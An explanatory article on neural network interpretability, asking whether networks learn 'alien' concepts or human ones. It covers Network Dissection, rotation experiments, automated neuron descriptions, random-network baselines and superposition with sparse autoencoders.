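# Alien representations in neural networks and whether they can be made to match human concepts

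## What it means for a network's representation to be alien

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an answer, such as the label "cat", through several rounds of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way form its internal representation of the input. People who study these numbers often hope to find properties they recognise, such as an edge, a wheel or an angry tone, and sometimes they do. Other parts of the computation don't seem to match anything people have a word for. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, call these parts alien.

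### Inside a small classifier

A standard teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits, which 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* builds up step by step. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the first layer has 784 neurons, one per pixel. Two middle layers of 16 neurons follow, then a last layer of 10, one for each digit. A neuron, or unit, is only a place that holds a number, and that number is its activation. In the first layer the activation is the brightness of the pixel. In every later layer it comes from the layer before:

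$$a = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b)$$

The $a_i$ are the activations of the previous layer. The weights $w_i$ set how much each one counts for or against, the bias $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. The most active of the ten final neurons gives the answer. The whole network has 13,002 weights and biases.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. A single neuron can be enough to represent one. For example, a neuron with positive weights on a short row of pixels and negative weights on the pixels just above and below has a high activation only when a thin bright line sits in that spot. Several neurons can also represent a feature together, as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the activations in a layer (say $0.6\,a_3 + 0.8\,a_7$). A single neuron is the direction with all its weight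 on that neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat directions as the general case and individual neurons as a convenient special case.

Engineers do not choose the 13,002 numbers. Training does, and the usual method goes back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They measured the error of a network as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

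where $c$ runs over the training examples, $j$ over the output neurons, $y$ is the output the network gave and $d$ the output it should have given. The procedure works backwards from the outputs to find how $E$ would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers $E$, and repeats. The middle layers enter the formula only through their effect on the outputs. Their desired states, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "are not specified by the task". Two networks with identical outputs have identical error, even if a person could read one of them like a diagram and make nothing of the other.

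Training can produce representations that match human concepts or ones that don't. One of the 1986 networks learned the relations in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Each person had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input indicated anyone's nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network had one middle-layer neuron that mostly separated the English from the Italians, another that encoded generation and another that encoded the branch of the family. It also got the four remaining facts right.

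3Blue1Brown hoped that the second layer of the digit classifier would pick up small edges and the third layer loops and long strokes. The trained network labels about 96% of new digits correctly, but in *Analyzing our neural network* the weights leading into the second layer look "almost random", with loose blobs instead of edges. The network also confidently labels an image of random noise as a 5. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a person would recognise the steps in between. The blobs don't show that the network has found some property foreign to people either, because a neuron can be hard to name for other reasons.

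### Four reasons a neuron may be hard to name

Some neurons respond to low-level patterns that people can see but seldom mention. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, gives the example of a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. He notes that a sweater's typical texture predicts the label very well, yet people do not go by it, probably because other cues are easier to make out from a distance. A stranger example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined neuron by neuron. Some of its early neurons respond where one side of a small patch is smooth and the other side is full of fine detail. These "high-low frequency detectors", which had no name before 2020, confused the team until it noticed that an object's boundary looks like this against an out-of-focus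 background, which makes the detectors easy to explain.

Some neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, the neuron labelled 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a quality these share by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. They found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no common element. They call such neurons polysemantic and suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. If so, each feature is an ordinary human concept, and only the way the network stores them is unusual. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that some parts of a network's structure, such as the weights between neurons, may have no meaning at all, in which case they contain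 no concept to find, human or alien.

Some patterns are alien because people cannot perceive them. In a well-known demonstration from 2014, which Freiesleben retells, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon. Something in the noise counted as evidence for "gibbon", and people cannot tell what it was by looking at the image. Later work found that some patterns of this kind, called non-robust features, also predict the correct label on new images, so not all of them are glitches.

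The remaining reason is that a network may represent something coherent and useful that has no name. The best-documented case comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned without any human games and plays far above human level. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for directions that scored higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. They kept the directions that helped another program learn and that carried information absent from human games. In one position illustrating such a concept, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and eases the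 pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers' closest label for the concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies.

Only the last two cases, the pattern nobody can perceive and the coherent idea nobody has named, are alien in the strict sense of matching no human concept. Textures and mixtures are easily mistaken for them because in all four cases the researcher can see that a neuron is active but cannot say why. Usage also differs between writers. Freiesleben counts the sweater texture as a non-human concept because people do not use it to recognise sweaters. But people can see, feel and name a knit, so only the network's reliance on it is foreign.

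The two strict cases also differ in how likely they are to stay alien. Schut and colleagues showed example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, though four is a small sample. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable" in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. On Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human as soon as at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. New human concepts can therefore appear, as the smartphone did within the last century, and AlphaZero's manoeuvre may become one. Hewitt and colleagues expect that examples like the panda noise will persist and that people will never be able to reason about them.

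### Olah's conjecture

If networks can contain both kinds of representation, the balance between them might shift as networks become more capable. The best-known answer is a 2019 guess by Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with him. Hubinger stressed that the text was his own interpretation, and Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

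The conjecture is that interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models become more capable. Very simple models, such as a linear regression with its short list of coefficients, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger models are much harder. Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that are only rough approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and closer to those people use. He expected this to continue until models reach about human level. Beyond that point, the concepts would stay crisp but become, in Hubinger's wording, "quite alien".

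Olah liked to present this as a graph, but he sketched it from what he expected, without data. The only evidence in the post is his impression that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. That comparison is relevant to the rising part of the curve but not to the final descent. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve, Olah answered that he could offer only "wild speculation". He added that he pictured abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more effort to absorb, so the descent means that understanding gets harder, not that it becomes impossible.

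Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later on the same forum, found the argument weak even for the part with evidence. He wrote that classifiers appear to use near-human concepts, but that it is hard to reason about these concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. He also objected that an illegible network could use familiar concepts that nobody can recover from its parts. Neuroscientists still struggle to identify a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even when other people grasp those concepts at once. Hubinger himself thought the drop at the end of the curve might only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a reader with AI assistance might see no drop.

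Studies of AlphaZero have since provided a little of the missing evidence, and it only partly fits the conjecture. The 2025 chess study found that AlphaZero, which plays well above human level, has concepts of the kind Olah had described, useful and learnable with effort. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and ordinary human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In this one system, at least, alien concepts exist alongside human ones.

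### Being active with a concept and doing its work

Freiesleben reaches a similarly mixed verdict about networks in general, but by a different argument. He starts with an inference he considers too popular among machine learning researchers, that because networks do things people do with concepts, they must have learned the same concepts and must store them in individual neurons. The first step fails because most tasks can be solved in more than one way. A classifier can separate sweaters from shoes by shape, by pleats and laces, by texture, or by an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background.

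His evidence that networks learn at least some human concepts comes partly from tests that start with a concept. A researcher collects images with and without the concept, finds the direction in a layer that separates the two sets, and checks whether moving along that direction changes the network's answers. These tests showed that an image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. He notes that the method needs examples of the concept, so it cannot find concepts that people lack. For those, he turns to cases like the panda, arguing that a network with all and only human concepts would not make such mistakes.

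That argument is slightly weaker than it seems. Freiesleben himself observes that the animal's obviously panda-like shape ought to overrule a gibbon-like texture, so a network could make this kind of error by giving a familiar cue too much weight, without using any alien feature. He therefore concludes only that networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts. He also speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

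His more lasting contribution is a definition of when part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, which he calls coactivation, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions, which he calls its functional role. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer do sums it could do before.

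One of the two conditions can hold without the other. Image classifiers have learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose such a network has a neuron that is active on nearly every photograph of a wolf. A researcher who looked only at its activity would label it "wolf", even though the network uses it to detect snow. Giving a familiar label to a different computation in this way can make a network look more human than it is. A search for alien representations ought to begin with the opposite pattern, a neuron whose removal changes the network's answers but whose activity doesn't match anything people can name.

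In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) applied the definition beyond image classifiers, to features in the language model Llama 3.1. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few entries from a large learned list. They reproduced the basic demonstrations, in which turning a feature up changes the text the model writes. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the context and how far the feature was turned up, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

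Researchers have very different expectations about what such tests will find. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues came to believe that the typical one is understandable. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect that even seemingly shared concepts would differ on close inspection. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of a network is alien after accounting for textures, mixtures and the limits of the tools.

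Whether training should make a network's representation less alien is a separate question. Freiesleben thinks it may be desirable to make a network rely on the same features as people where safety is at stake, as in self-driving cars, but doubts that it will be easy. Hewitt and colleagues would leave the network's weights unchanged and coin new words for what it has learned. Choosing between these approaches means weighing what a network loses by having to work with human concepts against what people lose if it doesn't use them.

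## Testing whether a neuron matches a concept people have a word for

Olah and colleagues examined neurons one at a time, which is slow and depends on the judgement of whoever is looking. A repeatable test needs a fixed list of concepts and a rule for deciding when a neuron matches one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, 2017) supplied both for image classifiers. Most later methods keep the basic idea but change the list, the score or how the description is written.

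### Scoring a neuron against a labelled list

The list comes from Broden, an image collection that the team made by merging five existing collections. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, each labelled with an ordinary English word. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

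The networks in the study are convolutional, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of numbers. The test treats this map as a guess about which pixels belong to a concept:

1. Run all the Broden images through the trained network and collect the maps of neuron $k$.
2. Find the cut-off that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
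3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image $x$ and keep the pixels above the cut-off. This is the neuron's active area, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the active area with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$, for every concept on the list.

The score is the intersection over union, the shared area divided by the area that either one covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

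The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that gave that score. For a whole layer, they counted unique detectors, the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten neurons that detect dogs add only one to the count.

A threshold of 0.04 is very lenient. Suppose a neuron's active area is 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and they share 300. Together they cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 300 = 3,700 pixels, so the score is 300/3,700, or about 0.08. That is twice the threshold, so the neuron counts as a dog detector, even though 70% of its active area lies outside dogs and it misses 90% of the dog pixels. Published examples of similarly loose matches include a neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet that scored 0.152 for "dog" but also responds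 to horses, and another that scored 0.144 for "airplane" but also responds to white ellipsoids.

Some leniency is unavoidable, because the active area is always about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels can therefore score at most about 0.05, even if every active pixel falls on it. Loosening the cut-off enlarges the active area, but it can also give different neurons the same label. In the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that a neuron selective for paintings and another selective for horses were then both labelled "brown".

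The number of detectors thus depends on two conventions, the cut-off and the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters how many neurons pass but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The method is therefore useful for comparing layers and networks, but poor for estimating what fraction of a network is human-readable.

### Colours first, objects later

To check the labels, the team had paid online raters assess neurons in AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers that the team had trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. Raters looked at the image patches that activated each neuron most and wrote a short phrase for it. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and neurons with valid phrases counted as interpretable. For these neurons, a further round of raters voted on both the human phrase and the automatic label without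 knowing which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Colour | Texture | Object | Approval of human phrase | Approval of automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

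Colours dominate the first layer, textures are more numerous in the fourth layer than in any other, and objects are the largest group from the third layer on. Parts, materials and scenes make up the remainder. The objects are surprising because the training labels named only places, not things such as lamps or beds.

The automatic labels were weakest for textures. In the fifth layer, raters approved 75% of the labels for object neurons but only 39% for texture neurons. Some disagreements between the method and people are hard to settle. The method labelled one neuron "chequered" where people wrote "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines". A façade of windows is chequered, so matching a neuron to a word on the list may not show which property the neuron responds to.

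The concepts that appear also depend on the training task. Networks trained on tasks built from the images themselves, such as restoring colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colour-restoring network, whose inputs had no colour, had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires.

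Deeper networks had more unique detectors. Among the trained classifiers, the 152-layer ResNet had the most and AlexNet the fewest. This is modest support for the rising part of Olah's curve, on which more capable models use crisper concepts. Zhou and colleagues warn that the count may favour networks with more neurons, and when unique detectors were measured as a share of all neurons in the layer, VGG, a network of intermediate depth, came first.

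### The rotation experiment

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that were right, almost any direction in the layer would match some concept, so a neuron that matched one would not be unusual. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer.

With two neurons the effect is easy to see. Let $a_1$ respond to dogs and $a_2$ to cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

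$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new neuron depends on both dogs and cars, so neither has a single-concept label. No information is lost, though, because $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers the dog neuron exactly.

The team did the same to all 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, using a random rotation $Q$. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and when the team varied the size of the rotation, the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. Readable directions are therefore unusual, and training had aligned many of them with individual neurons.

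The rotation costs no accuracy at all. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes the fifth layer and $g$ does everything after it. The later part can undo the rotation before it starts:

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^{T} Q f(x))$$

The two networks give the same answer to every image, but one is far less readable. The step that undoes the rotation could be considered artificial, so Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from scratch on top of a rotated layer. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the same retraining without the rotation.

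So a network can be accurate without being readable neuron by neuron, and a researcher who wants readability has to measure it separately. A network can also lose readability by accident. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but left it with markedly fewer detectors. The team guesses that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate during training.

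The experiment also shows that a low score does not necessarily mean a layer's representations are alien. The rotated layer is no more alien than the original. It still represents dogs and cars as directions, but the method misses them because it checks only individual neurons.

### When nothing on the list fits

A neuron may have no match because people have no concept for what it represents, or because the list lacks the word. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as a familiar concept missing from Broden. A neuron for the legs of wooden stools would also have no match, because its activations would cover so little of the area labelled "chair".

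People could describe 57 neurons in AlexNet's first layer, but raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for them. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the Broden dataset, whose colours and textures suited only a minority of these neurons. It would have been wrong to count the rest as alien, because people could describe them and Broden lacked suitable concepts.

The choice of images also affects the matches. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different labelled datasets lead to very different explanations of the same network. A longer list of concepts is more likely to contain the right word, but the researchers found that explanations that use more than 32 concepts are much less useful to people.

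La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user type in any concepts instead of relying on a fixed list. A segmentation model labels the pixels that fit each written concept. The method then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best overlaps with the neuron's activations. It divides these activations into five ranges and explains each range separately.

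On 512 neurons of a small ResNet, the average overlap was about as good as with human labels. For the strongest activations, it was 0.079, compared with 0.070 with human labels. The typical match is therefore loose, even with three concepts and free choice of words. The user still has to think of the concept before the method can find it.

Another approach leaves words out and asks whether a neuron's favourite images look alike. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, take the five images that activate a neuron most and average their similarity to one another. The similarity comes from a formula based on an image classifier's own layers. Such a score could pick out a coherent neuron that nobody has a name for, which a word list never could. (Odd-one-out tasks also avoid naming, but they compare a whole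 network with people.)

Klindt and colleagues checked the similarity formula against people's choices in an earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The formula predicted their choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not do so in the later layers, where neurons respond to objects.

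The team therefore applied the score only to an early layer, where directions they found by grouping similar activations scored higher than individual neurons. This fits with the rotation experiment, because well-chosen directions can be more readable than neurons even though random ones are less readable.

### Descriptions written and graded by models

Newer methods generate descriptions automatically. For image classifiers, MILAN trains a small network to describe the images that activate a neuron most, and CLIP-Dissect finds the best-fitting words with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. MAIA uses a language model that can also edit or generate images to test possible descriptions.

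For language models, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023. One model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description. A second model gets only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes polysemantic neurons in language models, still scores its descriptions this way, on text held back for the purpose:

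$$\text{Score}(E) = \text{Corr}(\hat{a}(E), a)$$

Here $E$ is the description, $\hat{a}(E)$ the activations predicted from it and $a$ the real ones.

How well a concept appears to match a neuron depends on the score used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three images that activate the neuron, "animal" and "pet" both fit perfectly. Intersection over union, calculated over all six images, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

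They turned this into two tests, and any sensible score should drop in both. One removes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests, among them intersection over union and correlation over evenly sampled inputs. Scores based on whether the most activating examples fit the concept never dropped when the concept became too broad. The human ratings of AlexNet are of this kind, so they can't show whether a label such as "dog" should have been narrower. Correlation failed when half the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly, a shortcut that Bills and colleagues had used.

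Asking people about every image would be better, but it is expensive and error-prone. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among online raters. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, raters would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers cut the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and correcting for rater error.

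The best descriptions in that comparison came from a method called Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It beat newer methods in which a language model writes free text, as we would expect if many neurons respond to mixtures of concepts.

Automated description has not solved the problem of features that people have no word for, because the describing model writes in ordinary language and can give only the nearest familiar phrase. A low score for a description may mean that the feature is alien, that it is a mixture, or that the describing model missed something obvious.

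### Plausible descriptions of random networks

A high score can also mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described the features the autoencoders found. To grade each description, it judged whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activate the feature.

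*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the similar scores were not simply due to broken grading.

Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the readable structure is already in the text and passes through a random network. Consistent with this, most features in random networks responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. The usual scores do not capture this difference, so someone relying on them can mistake words in a network's input for human concepts in the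 network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a standard analysis, found "activity" that tracked the people's emotions. The proposed remedy is to run every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. If $B$ is the number of copies and $n$ of them score at least as high as the real network, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

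$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary 0.05.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, using simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. Classifiers predicting whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from the random versions. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already present in the input.

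This warning applies less to image classifiers. In 2017, Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet in their comparison, and it had the fewest unique detectors of any network, so at least the object detectors they found came from training.

Comparison with random networks does not remove every ambiguity. *Dead Salmons* also describes a problem case for Freiesleben's second condition, that removing a part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Suppose two neurons both copy the input, and the output is on whenever either of them is on. Removing one changes nothing because the other still turns the output on, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Switching one on while the input is off changes the output, which reveals that neuron's role. The right intervention is obvious in a network this small, but finding it in a large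 one, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, is still an open problem.

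## Neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models seem to have such neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds to French text with one that responds to six unrelated short phrases. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to other units. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons are readable after all. If they are right, much of what looked alien in networks came from poor tools and avoidable faults in older networks.

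*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. Rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did, also makes its neurons polysemantic, without adding any features. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that researchers don't know. A commenter under the post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, a quantity from physics. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so a researcher who had never heard of it would conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

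### Three features in two neurons

The argument for superposition starts from networks having fewer neurons than concepts to represent. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about 3,000 neurons per layer, while the blog post *the shape of thoughts* estimates that language has at least tens of thousands of concepts. The network might therefore represent features as overlapping directions.

Take a layer with two neurons and draw its activations as a point on a plane, with one neuron on each axis. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features still fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

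$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{trumpet}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If $x$ is the strength of each feature in the image, the layer's activations are

$$h = x_{\text{cat}}\, d_{\text{cat}} + x_{\text{car}}\, d_{\text{car}} + x_{\text{trumpet}}\, d_{\text{trumpet}}$$

A later neuron can look for the cat by taking the dot product of $h$ with the cat direction. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the result is

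$$d_{\text{cat}} \cdot h = x_{\text{cat}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{\text{car}} + x_{\text{trumpet}})$$

The second term is interference from the other two features. How much harm it does depends on what else is in the image:

| In the image | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Trumpet reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
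| Cat, car and trumpet | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only a cat is present, the later neurons get the exact answer by treating negative readings as zero. If a cat and a car are present, both readings fall to half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and leave no signal in the layer.

The scheme therefore works best when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%. Anthropic's interpretability team found this pattern in a very small network that had 400 features to represent and only 30 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, when features were common the network represented only 30 of them, with one neuron each. As features became rarer, it began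 to represent several with the same neurons.

Both neurons in the worked example are polysemantic. The first is positive for cats and negative for cars and trumpets, and the second is positive for cars and negative for trumpets. Labelling the two neurons would not be enough to identify the three objects.

### Separating the features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden list. It is a separate network, trained to copy a layer's activations $h$ by way of a much longer list of numbers $f$:

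$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises active entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. The columns of $W_d$, which designers usually hold to a fixed length, are the directions of the learned features. In the worked example, a good autoencoder's $W_d$ would have three columns, one for each object, and the autoencoder would describe the point (0.5, 0.87) as one cat plus one car. The point also equals minus one trumpet, but the autoencoder can't describe it that way because the entries of $f$ cannot be negative.

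Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which features exist or how many there are, and its copy of the activations is imperfect. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's copy usually left a language model predicting text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder's list of features therefore missed some of what the network used, and a researcher who studies only that list can't tell whether the missing part was alien or ordinary. Neurons have since looked like a better alternative. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons, meaning small sets that work together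 on a task, can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence from people about image classifiers, gathered in three online experiments with 481 participants. The researchers took 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned a ten-entry dictionary from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the entry that was most often the strongest. They learned the dictionary using non-negative matrix factorisation, which is an older relative of the sparse autoencoder and builds activations only by adding parts together. Each participant judged either neurons or dictionary entries by choosing which of two new images belonged with those that strongly activated the neuron or entry. This was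 a version of the task that Zimmermann and colleagues had used.

Participants recognised the common pattern more reliably for dictionary entries than for neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The team also measured how far each dictionary entry $d$ coincided with a single neuron in a layer of $p$ neurons:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

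Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entry's weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is its length. With four neurons, the score is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, about 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. ResNet50's entries drew on more neurons than VGG16's. ResNet50 was therefore easier to interpret only when people judged dictionary entries rather than individual neurons.

The task, like Klindt and colleagues' similarity score, does not require a pattern to have a name. The result therefore favours dictionaries but does not show that their entries are human concepts.

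### Cammarata's retrained classifier

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers who examined InceptionV1 for *Zoom In*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for what the team had seen. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and on faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow".

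To test this, he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of neurons in the new last layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, neurons in the small versions should have mixed more unrelated things. Cammarata reports that they covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind.

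In these networks, less capacity produced coarser concepts that a person could still interpret. This fits poorly with one part of Olah's conjecture, that weaker models have confused concepts because they lack capacity.

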